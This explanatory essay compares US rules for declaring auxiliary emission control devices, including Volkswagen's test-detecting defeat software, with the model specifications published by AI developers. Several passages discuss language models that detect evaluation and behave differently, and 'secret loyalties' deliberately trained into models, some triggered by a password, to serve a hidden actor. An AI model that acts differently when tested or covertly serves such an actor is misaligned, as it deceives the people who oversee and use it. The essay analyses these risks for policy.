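# Mandatory Declaration of Behavior-Altering Mechanisms: Emissions Control Devices and AI Model Specifications

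## What is a behavior-altering mechanism, and why make its maker declare it?

A behavior-altering mechanism is any deliberate part of a product's design that changes how the product behaves under some condition. Most are ordinary engineering, such as a phone dimming its screen when the battery runs low or a car's engine computer adjusting fuel and exhaust flows as the engine warms up. In the United States, a carmaker must list and justify every auxiliary emission control device (AECD), which is any element of design, including software, that senses a condition in order to change how the emission controls work. Several laws and proposals would require a roughly comparable declaration from artificial intelligence developers about how they intend their models to behave.

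A declaration duty requires the maker to tell a regulator or the public about each such mechanism, usually before sale. One argument for it is that examiners can judge a product only by what it does while they examine it, and software can make it behave differently the rest of the time. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned the full emission controls on only during a test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Language models raise a similar worry, since they can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. Even when an outsider notices a difference, the maker can offer a cover story, which is an innocent explanation or name for a mechanism whose real purpose is hidden.

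### How a car gets its certificate

Diesel disputes are mostly about nitrogen oxides (NOx), highly reactive gases that engines emit when they burn fuel. Nitrogen dioxide, which regulators use as the indicator for the group, irritates the airways and aggravates asthma, and long exposure may help cause it, according to EPA's *Basic Information about NO2*. Nitrogen oxides also react in the air to form ozone and fine particles, which harm the lungs too. Car owners can't easily notice excess emissions, so the state has to check for them. Under the European rules that *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) describes, even the car's own diagnostic system looks for broken parts, such as a faulty NOx sensor, and not for high NOx emissions.

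No new car may enter commerce in the United States without a certificate of conformity, which is EPA's approval for a group of vehicles with similar design and emissions. Blubaugh (2021), in *EPA vehicle and engine compliance*, described the process from inside the agency. The maker tests prototypes for emissions and durability and submits an application. EPA reviews it, runs confirmatory tests on some vehicles, and issues the certificate. The maker can then begin sales but needs a new certificate every year. After sales begin, the maker tests customers' cars at low and high mileage, and EPA tests them in its own surveillance program. Blubaugh counted about 600 certificates across 36 makers of light-duty vehicles.

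To test a car, technicians put its drive wheels on the rollers of a dynamometer, a sort of treadmill. A driver follows a test cycle, a published pattern that fixes the car's speed for every second, while a hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust. In the oldest American procedure, the driver completes a city schedule, turns the engine off for ten minutes, and then repeats the first 505 seconds of the schedule, according to the regulation as reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Other cycles cover highway driving, hard acceleration, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

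A fixed test cycle lets EPA compare results across cars and laboratories. It also means that every engineer who designs a car knows exactly what the test will contain. An engine computer already reads speed, temperature and running time for ordinary purposes, and such readings can be enough to distinguish a car on rollers from one on a road.

Carmakers also do most of the testing themselves. They usually test pre-production prototypes and report the results to EPA, which confirms only about 15 to 20 percent of the fuel economy results, according to the US government's *How Vehicles Are Tested*. For emissions, EPA audits the makers' data and tests some new models. The agency therefore relies heavily on what the maker writes in the application.

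### Why a car may properly weaken its own controls

Engines cannot run with full emission control at every moment, so the law cannot demand it. For example, exhaust gas recirculation, which Muncrief and colleagues describe as the main NOx control on the generation of European diesels then on the road, mixes exhaust into the intake air. This lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms. But carmakers argue that recirculation can damage the hardware in some conditions. BMW told a German broadcaster that cold weather could harm parts such as the recirculation system's cooler, so the engine has to respond.

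American rules allow a device to weaken a vehicle's emissions controls in normal driving if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which the device acts, if the vehicle needs protection against damage or accident, or if the engine is starting and the device does no more than starting requires. Emergency vehicles have a separate exception. Any other device that weakens the controls in normal driving is a defeat device, which the law forbids.

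Engine protection is the most important exception here, because the claim is often true and an outsider can rarely tell when it is false. Renault explained high emissions in French tests by saying that its cars cut back recirculation below 17 °C and above 35 °C to protect the engine. Muncrief and colleagues found such explanations hard to make sense of as engineering. They argued that a thermostat holds a working engine at around 90 °C whatever the weather, so coolant or exhaust temperature would be a better guide to danger than outside air temperature. They added that the average temperature in Paris is below 17 °C for 83 percent of the time, which means the exception would apply there most of the time. Renault's stated reason may still have been true, but an examiner would need to know a lot about the engine to settle the matter.

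Even a true reason may not be legally sufficient. The European Union's top court held that preventing the "ageing or clogging up" of an engine does not justify such a device, and that only a risk of sudden and exceptional damage does. *Environmental Update* (2021), from the law firm Sidley, called this a sharp break with American readings of the same exception.

### What sets the conduct of a language model

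A language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts in training. The model first gains its general abilities through a long stage of training on a large amount of text. A later stage, called post-training, shapes its conduct and values, such as which requests it refuses, how frank it is, and whose instructions it follows when two conflict. In this stage, the developer trains the model on example conversations and on rankings of better and worse answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Claude write much material of this kind for training its successors.

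A developer can also set a model's behavior through the system prompt, which is text the developer gives the model before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps start every conversation with one to provide current information and encourage certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model.

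The software around the model can also alter its behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that ChatGPT users encounter along with the model. A developer could put a conditional behavior in any of these layers or in the model itself. For example, an instruction to steer users away from a competitor's product could be a plain English sentence in the system prompt, a line of code in a filter, or a trained behavior in the weights. Anyone with access can read the first two, but an inspector can't point to a specific line for a trained behavior, and the evidence of intent is in the training data and the developer's records.

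A model specification, or model spec, is a developer's document describing how it intends its model to behave. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes it from a system prompt, which usually carries operational details such as the tools available to the model. A spec usually addresses human readers and may not be in front of the model when it answers. Chan counted only two developers that had published a spec at the time of writing: OpenAI, with its *Model Spec* (2025 and other versions), and Anthropic, with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI writes its spec chiefly for people, while Anthropic writes chiefly for Claude and uses the text directly in training, which ties the declaration more closely to what it declares.

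Both documents describe how a model is meant to behave, unlike a carmaker's list of installed devices. OpenAI calls its spec "an interface, not an implementation" and usually aims it up to three months ahead of what its models do. Its models can also depart from the spec because training taught them behavior that contradicts it, or because they gave the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in new situations. Anthropic also warns that its models may not turn out as intended. So when an outsider sees a model depart from its spec, the cause may be an unfinished update, an accident of training, or something the developer put there and left out of the document.

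The last of these includes what researchers call a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term when someone has intentionally made a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor might be a government, a company or one executive. The definition excludes biases the model picked up by accident and preferences the developer announces. Some loyalties would act only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, and these closely resemble software that recognizes an emissions test. Others would have the model look for chances to advance the actor's interests in every conversation, and it is harder to say what triggering condition the developer would declare.

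### Three ways to mislead

When a regulator demands a declaration, a maker can still hide a mechanism by leaving it out, giving a false reason for it, or describing it vaguely.

The simplest way to hide a mechanism is to leave it out of the declaration. A carmaker omits a piece of software from its list, or an AI developer publishes a spec that doesn't mention a trained loyalty. Nothing in the document is untrue, so someone has to find the mechanism in the product to expose the omission. ICCT (2019) observed that defeat devices are normally computer code, which third parties can find difficult to access and analyze.

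A maker who gives a false reason lists the mechanism but misstates its purpose. "Reduces recirculation in cold air to protect the cooler" might describe a real precaution or a way to save money on hardware. The examiner at least knows the mechanism exists and can ask for the data behind the claim.

A vague entry is harder to challenge than a missing or false one, because it can be both present and true. BMW said one of its cars emitted more after a hot restart because recirculation had to drop temporarily to avoid damage to parts such as the particulate filter. Muncrief and colleagues objected that BMW had not given the exact triggering conditions, explained why they would damage the filter, or defined "temporarily". BMW was answering a journalist, but the same explanation on a regulatory form would leave an examiner with nothing to test. Even honest AI developers have an incentive to be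 vague. Chan warned that if the public grades them on how well their models follow their specs, they may blur or drop the rules that are hard to meet. OpenAI's own standard for a good rule would help prevent this. Under it, one reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule.

A declaration is accurate if every statement in it is true, and complete if it lists every mechanism it should. Anthropic publishes a single core system prompt for each current model. Some chats without web search use it, and the company says that other chats run on versions it does not publish there. The published prompt can therefore be accurate while the set is incomplete. This is not deception, since Anthropic says so on the page, but a reader who found the prompt elsewhere could easily think it was the only version.

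Completeness is much harder to check than accuracy. An examiner can test accuracy by comparing an entry with the product. To test completeness, the examiner has to search for something nobody has mentioned, without knowing when to stop. This is why Chan cautions that good adherence to a published spec does not rule out a secret loyalty, because the developer was unlikely to write the loyalty down. Some promises, though, are accurate only if nothing has been left out. For example, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, which is accurate only if no such message exists anywhere in those products.

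### Declaring is not the same as being allowed

A duty to declare is separate from a ban, and a maker can break either without breaking the other. A carmaker that forgets to list a harmless device has broken only the duty to declare. A carmaker that fully discloses a forbidden device has met that duty, but the regulator can still refuse the certificate. To enforce a ban, the regulator has to judge whether the mechanism is justified, which may take months of argument over technical details such as engine coolers, while to enforce the duty it first has to check only whether the mechanism is on the list.

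Europe and the United States offered something close to a natural comparison. Muncrief and colleagues found the two bans on defeat devices nearly identical in wording, with nearly identical exceptions. But the American rule also told makers to submit a list of devices with reasons, and gave EPA explicit authority to review them. The European rules then in force set out no procedure for disclosing a device or claiming an exception, and Volkswagen's witnesses before a British parliamentary committee relied on the point that European law did not require makers to "declare software". (Proposals to require more documentation were already in draft.)

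In AI, by contrast, a duty to declare a mechanism can exist without a ban on it. A developer could then satisfy the duty by stating in its spec that the model favors the developer's own products. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* holds that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly. The paper treats secret loyalties as a different problem because their makers design them to escape that scrutiny.

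The value of a declaration duty is least certain for covert software. The duty may make an innocent-sounding explanation harder to sustain because of when the explanation is due. Without the duty, a maker can wait until someone finds the mechanism, learn how much they know, and pick an explanation to fit. With it, the maker must explain the mechanism in writing before anyone asks, and a maker who stayed silent has to account for the silence as well as the software. But a company willing to hide a mechanism may be just as willing to falsify a form, and a regulator who approves a false reason lends it some authority. AI developers can also say the behavior was an accident, which may well be true because training sometimes produces behavior that nobody intended. That excuse is much less available to a carmaker whose engineers wrote a test-detecting switch.

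## What must a US carmaker declare about each auxiliary emission control device?

Before EPA certifies a car, the maker must list every auxiliary emission control device on it for the agency and state what each device senses, what it controls and why the car has it. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the maker must also justify it in detail and explain why it is not a defeat device. These requirements are in § 86.1844-01(d)(11) of the federal environmental regulations. The current wording is in *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

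### What counts as a device

EPA defines an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) as any element of design that "senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine RPM, transmission gear, manifold vacuum, or any other parameter" to switch part of the emission controls on or off, delay it or adjust it. (Manifold vacuum is the suction in the engine's intake, which shows how hard the engine is working.) An element of design can be hardware, software or a calibration, the set of specifications that tunes a component, such as the temperature at which a valve closes.

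An element of design can also be "the results of systems interaction", which makes it harder to hide a mechanism by splitting it up. Suppose one program estimates how long the car has been running, and another reads the estimate and closes a valve in the emission controls after 25 minutes. Neither program looks suspicious alone, but on a plain reading their combined effect is an AECD, and the maker has to list it.

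A device can be an AECD whether it weakens or strengthens the emission controls, and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Makers must therefore list even software that makes the exhaust cleaner. An honest list will mostly contain ordinary engineering, and an examiner has to pick out the few entries worth questioning.

### When a device is a defeat device

An AECD is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a car is reasonably likely to meet in normal driving, unless one of four exceptions applies. The eCFR gives them as follows:

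- **The test covers the conditions.** They are "substantially included in driving cycles specified in this subpart" or in the fuel economy tests. Any extra pollution then shows up in the car's official results, and the car still has to meet the limits.
- **The vehicle needs protection.** The need for the device is "justified in terms of protecting the vehicle against damage or accident". The maker has to justify a need, so it isn't enough that the device makes the engine last a little longer or run more smoothly.
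- **The engine is starting.** The device "does not go beyond the requirements of engine starting". A cold engine needs different settings to fire at all, but the exception ends when that need does.
- **The vehicle is for emergencies.** The device applies only to emergency vehicles, and they need it to avoid losing speed, torque or power because of an abnormal condition in the emission controls. EPA's examples are a clogged particulate trap and an empty tank of diesel exhaust fluid, a liquid that some diesels use to reduce NOx. A fire truck should not slow down on the way to a fire for either reason.

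The word "or" comes before the last exception, so a device needs to meet only one of them. A device that is truly necessary to prevent damage can therefore be legal even if it stays inactive through every official test. Summaries sometimes wrongly combine the exceptions, as if a device had to protect the engine and also operate during the test.

A device that weakens the controls only outside normal use is not a defeat device, so it needs no exception. Intent is not part of the definition. An engineer who honestly misjudges how much protection an engine needs can produce a defeat device, and EPA does not have to show that the software recognizes a test. A device qualifies if it makes the controls work less well in normal driving and no exception applies.

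The US protection exception does not specify how severe or sudden the damage must be, whereas the European Union's top court has specified this for Europe. A carmaker in the United States can therefore argue that slow wear counts, and EPA can reply that slow wear does not create a need to pollute more.

### What the maker files, and when

The carmaker files its application in stages. Part 1 contains the list of AECDs and their justifications, and EPA will not issue a certificate without it. Part 2 is usually due by January 1 of the model year, when the cars may already be on sale. It identifies the software, AECDs and other design elements that control emissions, and gives basic calibration information for systems such as exhaust gas recirculation (EGR).

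The maker must submit more detailed material only if EPA asks for it in writing. EPA can demand a technical description of each AECD, its detailed calibration, and anything else needed to show that the car has no defeat device. The maker has 15 business days to answer, though it can request an extension. It must keep most of these records for eight years.

EPA therefore normally certifies a car based on a description. Neither part of the application has to contain the engine computer's code. EPA may even ask for less information than the regulation lists, provided the maker keeps the records. But an authorized representative of the company must sign the request for a certificate, which includes a statement that the cars comply with all applicable regulations. Those regulations include the duty to list AECDs, so a maker that leaves one out has also signed an untrue statement.

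EPA has sometimes asked about a specific strategy directly. For cars under the older Tier 2 standards, makers had to state in the application whether the design included a "lean-on-cruise" calibration, which gives the engine significantly more air than it needs to burn its fuel while the car is travelling above 40 miles per hour and not slowing down. A maker that proposed to use one also had to explain when and why. A maker that leaves a device off an open-ended list can later claim, as a cover story, that it didn't think the device counted, but this is much harder to claim after answering "no" to a specific question.

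When a maker changes a car during the year in a way that creates a new vehicle configuration, it must notify EPA no later than when it puts the change into production. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on emissions. The maker doesn't have to wait for approval, but by going ahead it consents to recall the cars at its own expense if EPA finds they break the standards.

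The maker must update Part 1 to reflect such changes and any corrections, but it may not use an update to "correct a misbuild situation" in cars already on the market. A misbuilt car is presumably one that differs from the car in the application. If so, a maker whose cars turn out to contain an unlisted device cannot solve the problem by adding the device to the application afterward.

### An example entry

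A hypothetical diesel car reduces EGR when its engine overheats. The EGR cooler passes heat from the exhaust gas into the engine's coolant. Closing the EGR valve removes that heat load, so there is a real engineering reason to do it in an emergency. The table shows an entry for this car that could pass and a version that should fail. All the figures are made up.

| Item | Entry that could pass | Entry that should fail |
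|---|---|---|
| Name | EGR reduction, engine overheating | Same |
| Senses | Coolant temperature | Same |
| Controls | EGR valve | Same |
| Trigger | Coolant above 112 °C for 5 seconds | Coolant above 94 °C for 5 seconds |
| Effect | Valve closes fully, and NOx emissions triple | Same |
| Duration | Until coolant falls below 106 °C | Until coolant falls below 88 °C |
| Reason | Removes heat before the coolant boils and damages the engine | Same |
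| Supporting data | Coolant boils at 120 °C. The car reaches the trigger only when towing uphill in extreme heat | Coolant boils at 120 °C. The car reaches the trigger in most highway driving in warm weather |
| Exception claimed | Protection against damage | Same |

The maker has two possible defenses for the first version. It can argue that towing uphill in extreme heat is not normal use, which would mean the device is not a defeat device. If EPA disagrees because people do tow trailers in summer, the maker can claim the protection exception, since the trigger is close to the boiling point and the device switches off once the danger has passed.

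The second version fails because highway driving in warm weather is normal use. The coolant is still 26 °C below boiling when the valve closes, so for most of the time the device is active, there is no damage to prevent. The exceptions for engine starting and emergency vehicles do not apply, because the device operates long after the engine has started and the car is not an emergency vehicle. If the car rarely reaches 94 °C in the laboratory, the official test does not substantially include these conditions either.

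A trigger of 80 °C would close the valve during even more driving, but the maker would gain less from it. A working engine runs at around 90 °C, so the valve would also close during the official test. The maker could then invoke the exception for conditions that the test covers, but the test would record the tripled NOx and the car would probably exceed the limit. A dishonest maker would profit most from a trigger that is common in ordinary driving but rare during the test.

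The reason is worded identically in the table's two versions, which differ only in their numbers. Yet the sentence that creates the filing duty does not expressly require those numbers. It requires the maker to list the "parameters" that each device senses and controls, and coolant temperature is a parameter whether the threshold is 112 °C or 94 °C. A maker could leave out the rows for trigger, duration and supporting data, which would make the two entries identical.

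EPA guards against this by requiring a "detailed" justification, and it can also demand the full calibration. Its requirements are more specific for gasoline cars under the newer Tier 3 standards. These cars' engines sometimes add extra fuel to the mixture to protect hot components. The maker must identify the components, state their temperature limits and describe how the strategy corresponds to those limits. An equivalent requirement for EGR would immediately expose the second entry.

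### Who has to prove what

EPA can designate a vehicle design for investigation as a possible defeat device, and the regulation sets no minimum level of suspicion for doing so. The maker must then show "to EPA's satisfaction" that the design contains no strategies that "unnecessarily reduce emission control effectiveness" in normal driving, compared with what the car achieves on the official tests. In the example, the maker has to show that closing the valve at 94 °C is necessary, and EPA does not have to prove that the temperature is too low. If the maker cannot show this, its explanation fails even if nobody has shown it to be a lie.

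EPA can also require the maker to explain its test programs, engineering evaluations, calibrations, computer algorithms and design strategies for operation both during and outside the official test. This inspection goes much deeper than the application. It also helps EPA check the maker's stated reason for a device, because a company that installed one to protect an engine should have records of its engineers' concerns about engine damage. The agency may test any vehicle under conditions that drivers would normally meet, so the maker cannot know in advance exactly what the tests will include.

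The word "unnecessarily" seems a weak basis for arguing that some other need, such as better fuel economy, made the reduction necessary. The regulation separately bans every defeat device, and the definition has no exception for fuel economy. The equivalent rule for heavy trucks, reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, refers explicitly to the exceptions in the definition.

In cold weather, EPA uses a numerical guideline as well as engineering judgment. For carbon monoxide, it draws a straight line between the emission limit that applies at 25 °F (−4 °C) and the limit at 68 °F (20 °C). If those limits are *C* and *W*, the guideline at a temperature *T* in between is:

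*C* + (*W* − *C*) × (*T* − 25) / 43

Suppose the limits are 10 grams per mile at the cold temperature and 4 at the warm one. The guideline at 46.5 °F, halfway between the two, is 7 grams. A car that emits 6 grams there is within the guideline, but EPA may investigate one that emits 8. If a car emits 11 grams, above even the cold-temperature limit, EPA considers it to have a defeat device "without further investigation".

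Under the automatic rule, the maker cannot offer any explanation, even a true one. The regulation is less strict for hydrocarbons and for the combined total of organic gases and NOx. If a car exceeds its cold-weather limit for these at a milder temperature, it is presumed to have a defeat device, but the maker can present evidence that something else caused the result.

Makers must also address temperature, even if they are not suspected of wrongdoing. With Part 2 of the application, they must submit an engineering evaluation showing that emissions of NOx and other covered pollutants on the main city and highway tests have no "discontinuity" between 20 °F and 86 °F (−7 °C to 30 °C). Renault's cars cut back exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) below 17 °C, which is inside this range. Under the current American rule, the maker of such a car would have to show that its NOx emissions did not jump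 at that point. A maker might avoid an abrupt jump by reducing EGR gradually, but it would then have to justify the reduction across a range of temperatures.

If EPA rejects the maker's justification and no other exception applies, the device is a defeat device and no new car may have it. EPA can deny the certificate, or suspend or revoke one it has already issued. The Clean Air Act also provides for civil penalties and remedial action.

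EPA can sanction a carmaker for breaking the information requirements alone. It may require the carmaker to submit both parts of the application for all its vehicle groups before certification in later model years, which removes the extra time normally allowed for Part 2. EPA can also act against the carmaker's certificates and seek penalties.

### How the rule developed

The core of the definition dates from the 1970s. A motorcycle rule numbered for the 1978 model year, which CustomsMobile's *Defeat devices, prohibition* reproduces, lists almost the same parameters. With some exceptions, it bans any design element that senses one of them and makes the emission controls less effective in normal urban riding. One exception covers conditions that the federal test substantially includes, and the word "or" follows it here too.

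A later ban, numbered for 1994, applied only to gasoline-fueled cars and light trucks, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2010). It already included the straight-line guideline for cold-temperature carbon monoxide emissions. The current framework for light vehicles dates from 1999 and covers every fuel unless a provision specifies otherwise. Heavy vehicles and their engines have a separate ban, numbered for 2004, which is still in force according to the eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices*.

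The filing duty has barely changed in 15 years. The 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* required carmakers to list all AECDs and the parameters they sensed and controlled. For any AECD that reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls, carmakers also had to give a detailed justification and explain why it was not a defeat device. Volkswagen was therefore subject to essentially the same duty while it was selling its rigged diesels.

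Part 2 has changed more. In 2011, makers had to give part numbers for emission-related components and AECDs. They now also have to identify the software that controls emissions, by part number or some other convention. An examiner can use this identifier to check whether the software in a customer's car is the version the maker declared, but not to learn what the software does.

EPA most recently amended the filing requirements and the ban on defeat devices in February 2026, after leaving both unchanged in 2025. The sentence on listing AECDs kept all its main elements. Under the earlier ban, a copy of which J. J. Keller published in December 2025, the maker had to show that the design did not unnecessarily weaken the controls compared with the driving cycles, the fuel economy tests or a separate test of air conditioning efficiency. The amendment removed the air conditioning test from this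 burden of proof and left the rest unchanged.

The change may be a by-product of climate policy. EPA's *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025) proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and included amendments to Part 86. Separate standards limit NOx and other conventional pollutants, and the definition of a defeat device still protects those limits.

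### Who can read the list

The public generally cannot read a maker's list of AECDs. EPA treats everything in an application as confidential until the date the car goes on sale, according to J. J. Keller's *Practices for handling confidential business information* (2026). If the maker has not named that date, or if it passes before EPA issues the certificate, the application stays confidential until EPA issues the certificate. After that, § 1068.11 of the regulations determines what EPA may release.

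*Class Determination 1-13, Confidentiality of Business Information Submitted in Certification Applications*, which EPA (2014) dates to March 2013, placed AECDs in a category of information that can stay confidential indefinitely, even after the car goes on sale. The maker has to claim confidentiality, and in doing so it represents that it has kept the information secret, that others cannot readily obtain it by legitimate means, and that disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position. EPA can require evidence for these claims.

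The determination applied to model years from 2013 onward. EPA revised its confidentiality rules in 2023, but it may well treat AECDs the same way under the new rules, because the 2013 determination largely continued a practice dating from 1977.

The argument for keeping AECD lists secret is that they could reveal trade secrets by showing competitors how a company solved a difficult engineering problem. EPA reasoned that public disclosure was unlikely to make the filings less reliable, because carmakers must submit them to get a certificate.

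The Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to keep emission data secret, so an independent laboratory that finds high NOx on the road can compare its measurements with the car's official test results. But if the maker has successfully claimed confidentiality, the laboratory cannot find out whether the maker declared the device that caused the high emissions, or what reason it gave. Only the regulator can then compare the maker's public explanation with the one in its application.

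## Did the duty to declare make Volkswagen's cover story harder to sustain?

Volkswagen engineers called the test-detecting software the "acoustic function", an innocent-sounding name. There is no sign that anyone used the name with American regulators. Volkswagen told them nothing about the software for years, then gave them false technical explanations for the pollution it caused. The duty to declare helps explain why the name was of no use outside the company, but it did not make Volkswagen declare the software.

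Evidence of what happened inside Volkswagen comes from a plea agreement and lawsuits by three states. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three federal crimes in 2017 and agreed that the Statement of Facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* was true. New York, Maryland and Massachusetts had sued the company in July 2016. Their account goes back further and includes more internal email, but its claims are allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen CEO knew of emissions trouble 10 years ago, prosecutor says*, Volkswagen replied that the claims were "essentially not new", neither admitting nor denying them.

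### From engine noise to test detection

New York traced the software to 1999, when Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was developing large diesel engines for Europe, according to Fortune's *New York Piles on Volkswagen With Another Lawsuit Over ‘Dieselgate’* (2016). The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties*, filed in parallel, gives more detail. Audi's engineers found that they could remove the clatter diesel engines make when they start by injecting extra fuel at ignition, a technique called pilot injection. But this also pushed the engine over the European emission limits in the laboratory. Audi allegedly solved the problem with software that recognized the European test cycle and switched pilot injection off during it. Audi sold cars with this software in Europe from 2004 to 2008 and called it the acoustic function, after the noise reduction.

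The name was therefore a half-truth at first. The software did control something that made the engine quieter, so an engineer could have described it that way without lying, but the name left out the test.

Volkswagen's American project, called US'07 internally, began with a new 2.0-liter diesel engine. The company admitted that supervisors realized they could not build a diesel that met the stricter NOx limits due in 2007 and also attracted enough American customers. Its engineers borrowed the idea of software with two modes from Audi.

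According to the Maryland complaint, Volkswagen's engineers had chosen a device that traps NOx and has to be cleaned regularly by running the engine on extra fuel. Cleaning it often enough to meet the limits, along with heavy exhaust gas recirculation (EGR), produced so much soot that the car's particulate filter would clog and break within 50,000 miles, while the law required the emission controls to last 120,000. The main alternative was to spray urea into the exhaust, which would have meant licensing a competitor's technology and finding room for a tank in a small car.

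The borrowed software made the car clean the trap often and recirculate plenty of exhaust during a test, but do much less of both on the road. By then, the software's name described very little of its purpose. Volkswagen admitted that its cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx on the road as American standards allowed.

### Who the name was for

The engineers who worked on the software knew its real purpose despite its name. On May 17, 2006, one of them warned colleagues in Volkswagen's engine development department by email that the acoustic function was "nearly always activated" in the project's current data. In the same email, he called it pure cycle-beating, the industry's term for software that detects an official test and cheats on it, and wrote that in this form it could "absolutely not be used for US'07".

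According to Volkswagen's admissions, managers also knew about the software. In the fall of 2006, engineers objected to it and raised the matter with the supervisor of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November they briefed him on the software's purpose and design. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor also let the project continue after a contentious meeting in October 2007, although he knew that the cars could pass American tests only with the software.

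So the name was probably most useful on paper, where people outside this circle might see it. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues studied the software using technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The documents carry a copyright notice from Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, and call the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition" (the customer was Volkswagen). In one document, the detector's diagram is on page 3,102 of 8,771. A calibration engineer who came across the diagram would have had little reason to stop, although anyone who studied it closely could have worked out what the detector did.

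A plain description of the software was more dangerous to the company than the software's name. In 2012, engineers investigating hardware failures in customers' cars suspected that the cars were getting stuck in test mode, which they were not built to withstand for long. The engineers explained this to two supervisors in separate meetings, using a document that showed how the software worked. Volkswagen admitted that both supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document.

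The engineers then improved the software. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they recognized a test. To make recognition more reliable, the engineers added a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns, and a senior supervisor approved the feature in April 2013. (Contag and colleagues found steering checks in firmware dating from 2009, so he may have been approving the activation of code that already existed.)

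Even the innocent name "acoustic function" may eventually have become a liability. The Maryland Department of the Environment alleged that Volkswagen had references to the function removed from the engine computer's documentation. If this is true, someone had concluded that an outsider who found the name would ask about it and would not be satisfied with the answer "it reduces noise."

### What Volkswagen told the regulators

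American regulators asked about devices of this kind before the first of these cars went on sale. According to the Maryland complaint, managers from Volkswagen and Audi met on October 3, 2006 with officials of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for California and works in parallel with EPA. The officials repeatedly asked for more detail about auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs). Volkswagen's report of the meeting allegedly recorded a promise to identify each device and describe what it did and how it affected emissions.

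The request set off a discussion inside the company. In November, a manager at the American subsidiary emailed colleagues in Germany to explain what regulators would consider a defeat device. His example, an EGR system that worked adequately under test conditions but not outside them, came close to describing the software Volkswagen was developing.

By March 2007, Volkswagen had also lost the possible excuse that it thought emission controls had to work only during the official tests. At a second meeting, it argued that the tests already covered normal driving, which would have made anything outside them abnormal. A CARB official replied that he expected emission controls to work outside the tests as well. Volkswagen wrote in its report of the meeting, as quoted by Maryland, that "Volkswagen agrees."

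If these allegations are accurate, the duty to declare made employees discuss in writing what the rule meant years before anyone found the software, while they could still have changed the design. Those discussions would later have made it hard for Volkswagen to argue that its engineers had misunderstood an obscure foreign regulation. But they didn't stop the project, and the November meeting at which a supervisor told engineers not to get caught came only weeks after CARB's first request.

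At the certification meetings, Volkswagen's employees described the diesel technology in detail but left out the software. James Liang, an engineer who attended some of the meetings, admitted that his colleagues had hidden the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*. Each model year needed its own certificate, so Volkswagen had to repeat the omission at new meetings every year.

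In 2014, Volkswagen began actively explaining itself to regulators. It admitted falsely telling regulators and customers that a software update that year was meant to improve the cars, when employees knew that the update also used the steering wheel to detect tests more easily. That spring, Volkswagen learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured very high NOx emissions from two of its models on the road. Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. On October 1, employees gave CARB various false reasons for the gap between road and laboratory emissions, including driving patterns and technical issues.

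The states' complaints allege that in late 2014 Volkswagen presented a recall to regulators as a "pro-active" upgrade that made its model of the particulate filter more accurate. Its own engineers estimated that the updated cars would still emit five or ten times the legal limit, depending on the engine. When CARB asked about soot in the filter in May 2015, one engineer wrote to his colleagues, "Come up with the story please!"

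Nobody in either account mentions noise to a regulator. Volkswagen instead blamed the driver, the route, the hardware or an inaccurate calculation, and avoided mentioning software that deliberately weakened the controls. According to Maryland, Audi's written submission to CARB in February 2015 about its larger diesels attributed the high readings to Los Angeles driving and to the position of the catalyst under the floor. Audi stated that there was "no intervention in the control strategy" and therefore concluded that the car complied with the AECD rule.

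The duty to declare probably pushed Volkswagen toward such stories. Without it, the company could have admitted that a function existed and defended its purpose, as Renault did in France. In the United States, admitting the function would have raised the question of why Volkswagen had not declared it. The company could therefore only blame physical causes, which CARB could check by running its own unusual tests on the cars.

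Volkswagen's cover stories still lasted about 17 months. They ended when CARB refused to certify the 2016 models without exact figures for how the software controlled urea injection, while unsold cars accumulated at the ports. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for hiding the software at a meeting with CARB the next day. At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on September 3.

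### Filling in the missing entry

Drafting the entry that the law required helps explain why Volkswagen left the acoustic function off its list. Contag and colleagues worked out in detail what the software sensed.

When the engine started, the analyzed version of the software assumed that a test might be under way if the coolant, fuel and oil were each between −50 °C and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 meters above sea level. Almost any car at low altitude would meet these conditions. The software then looked for evidence that the car was not on a test, mainly by comparing the distance driven with the time elapsed. It stored several profiles, each with upper and lower limits on the distance a car should have covered at every moment, and several of these closely followed official test cycles.

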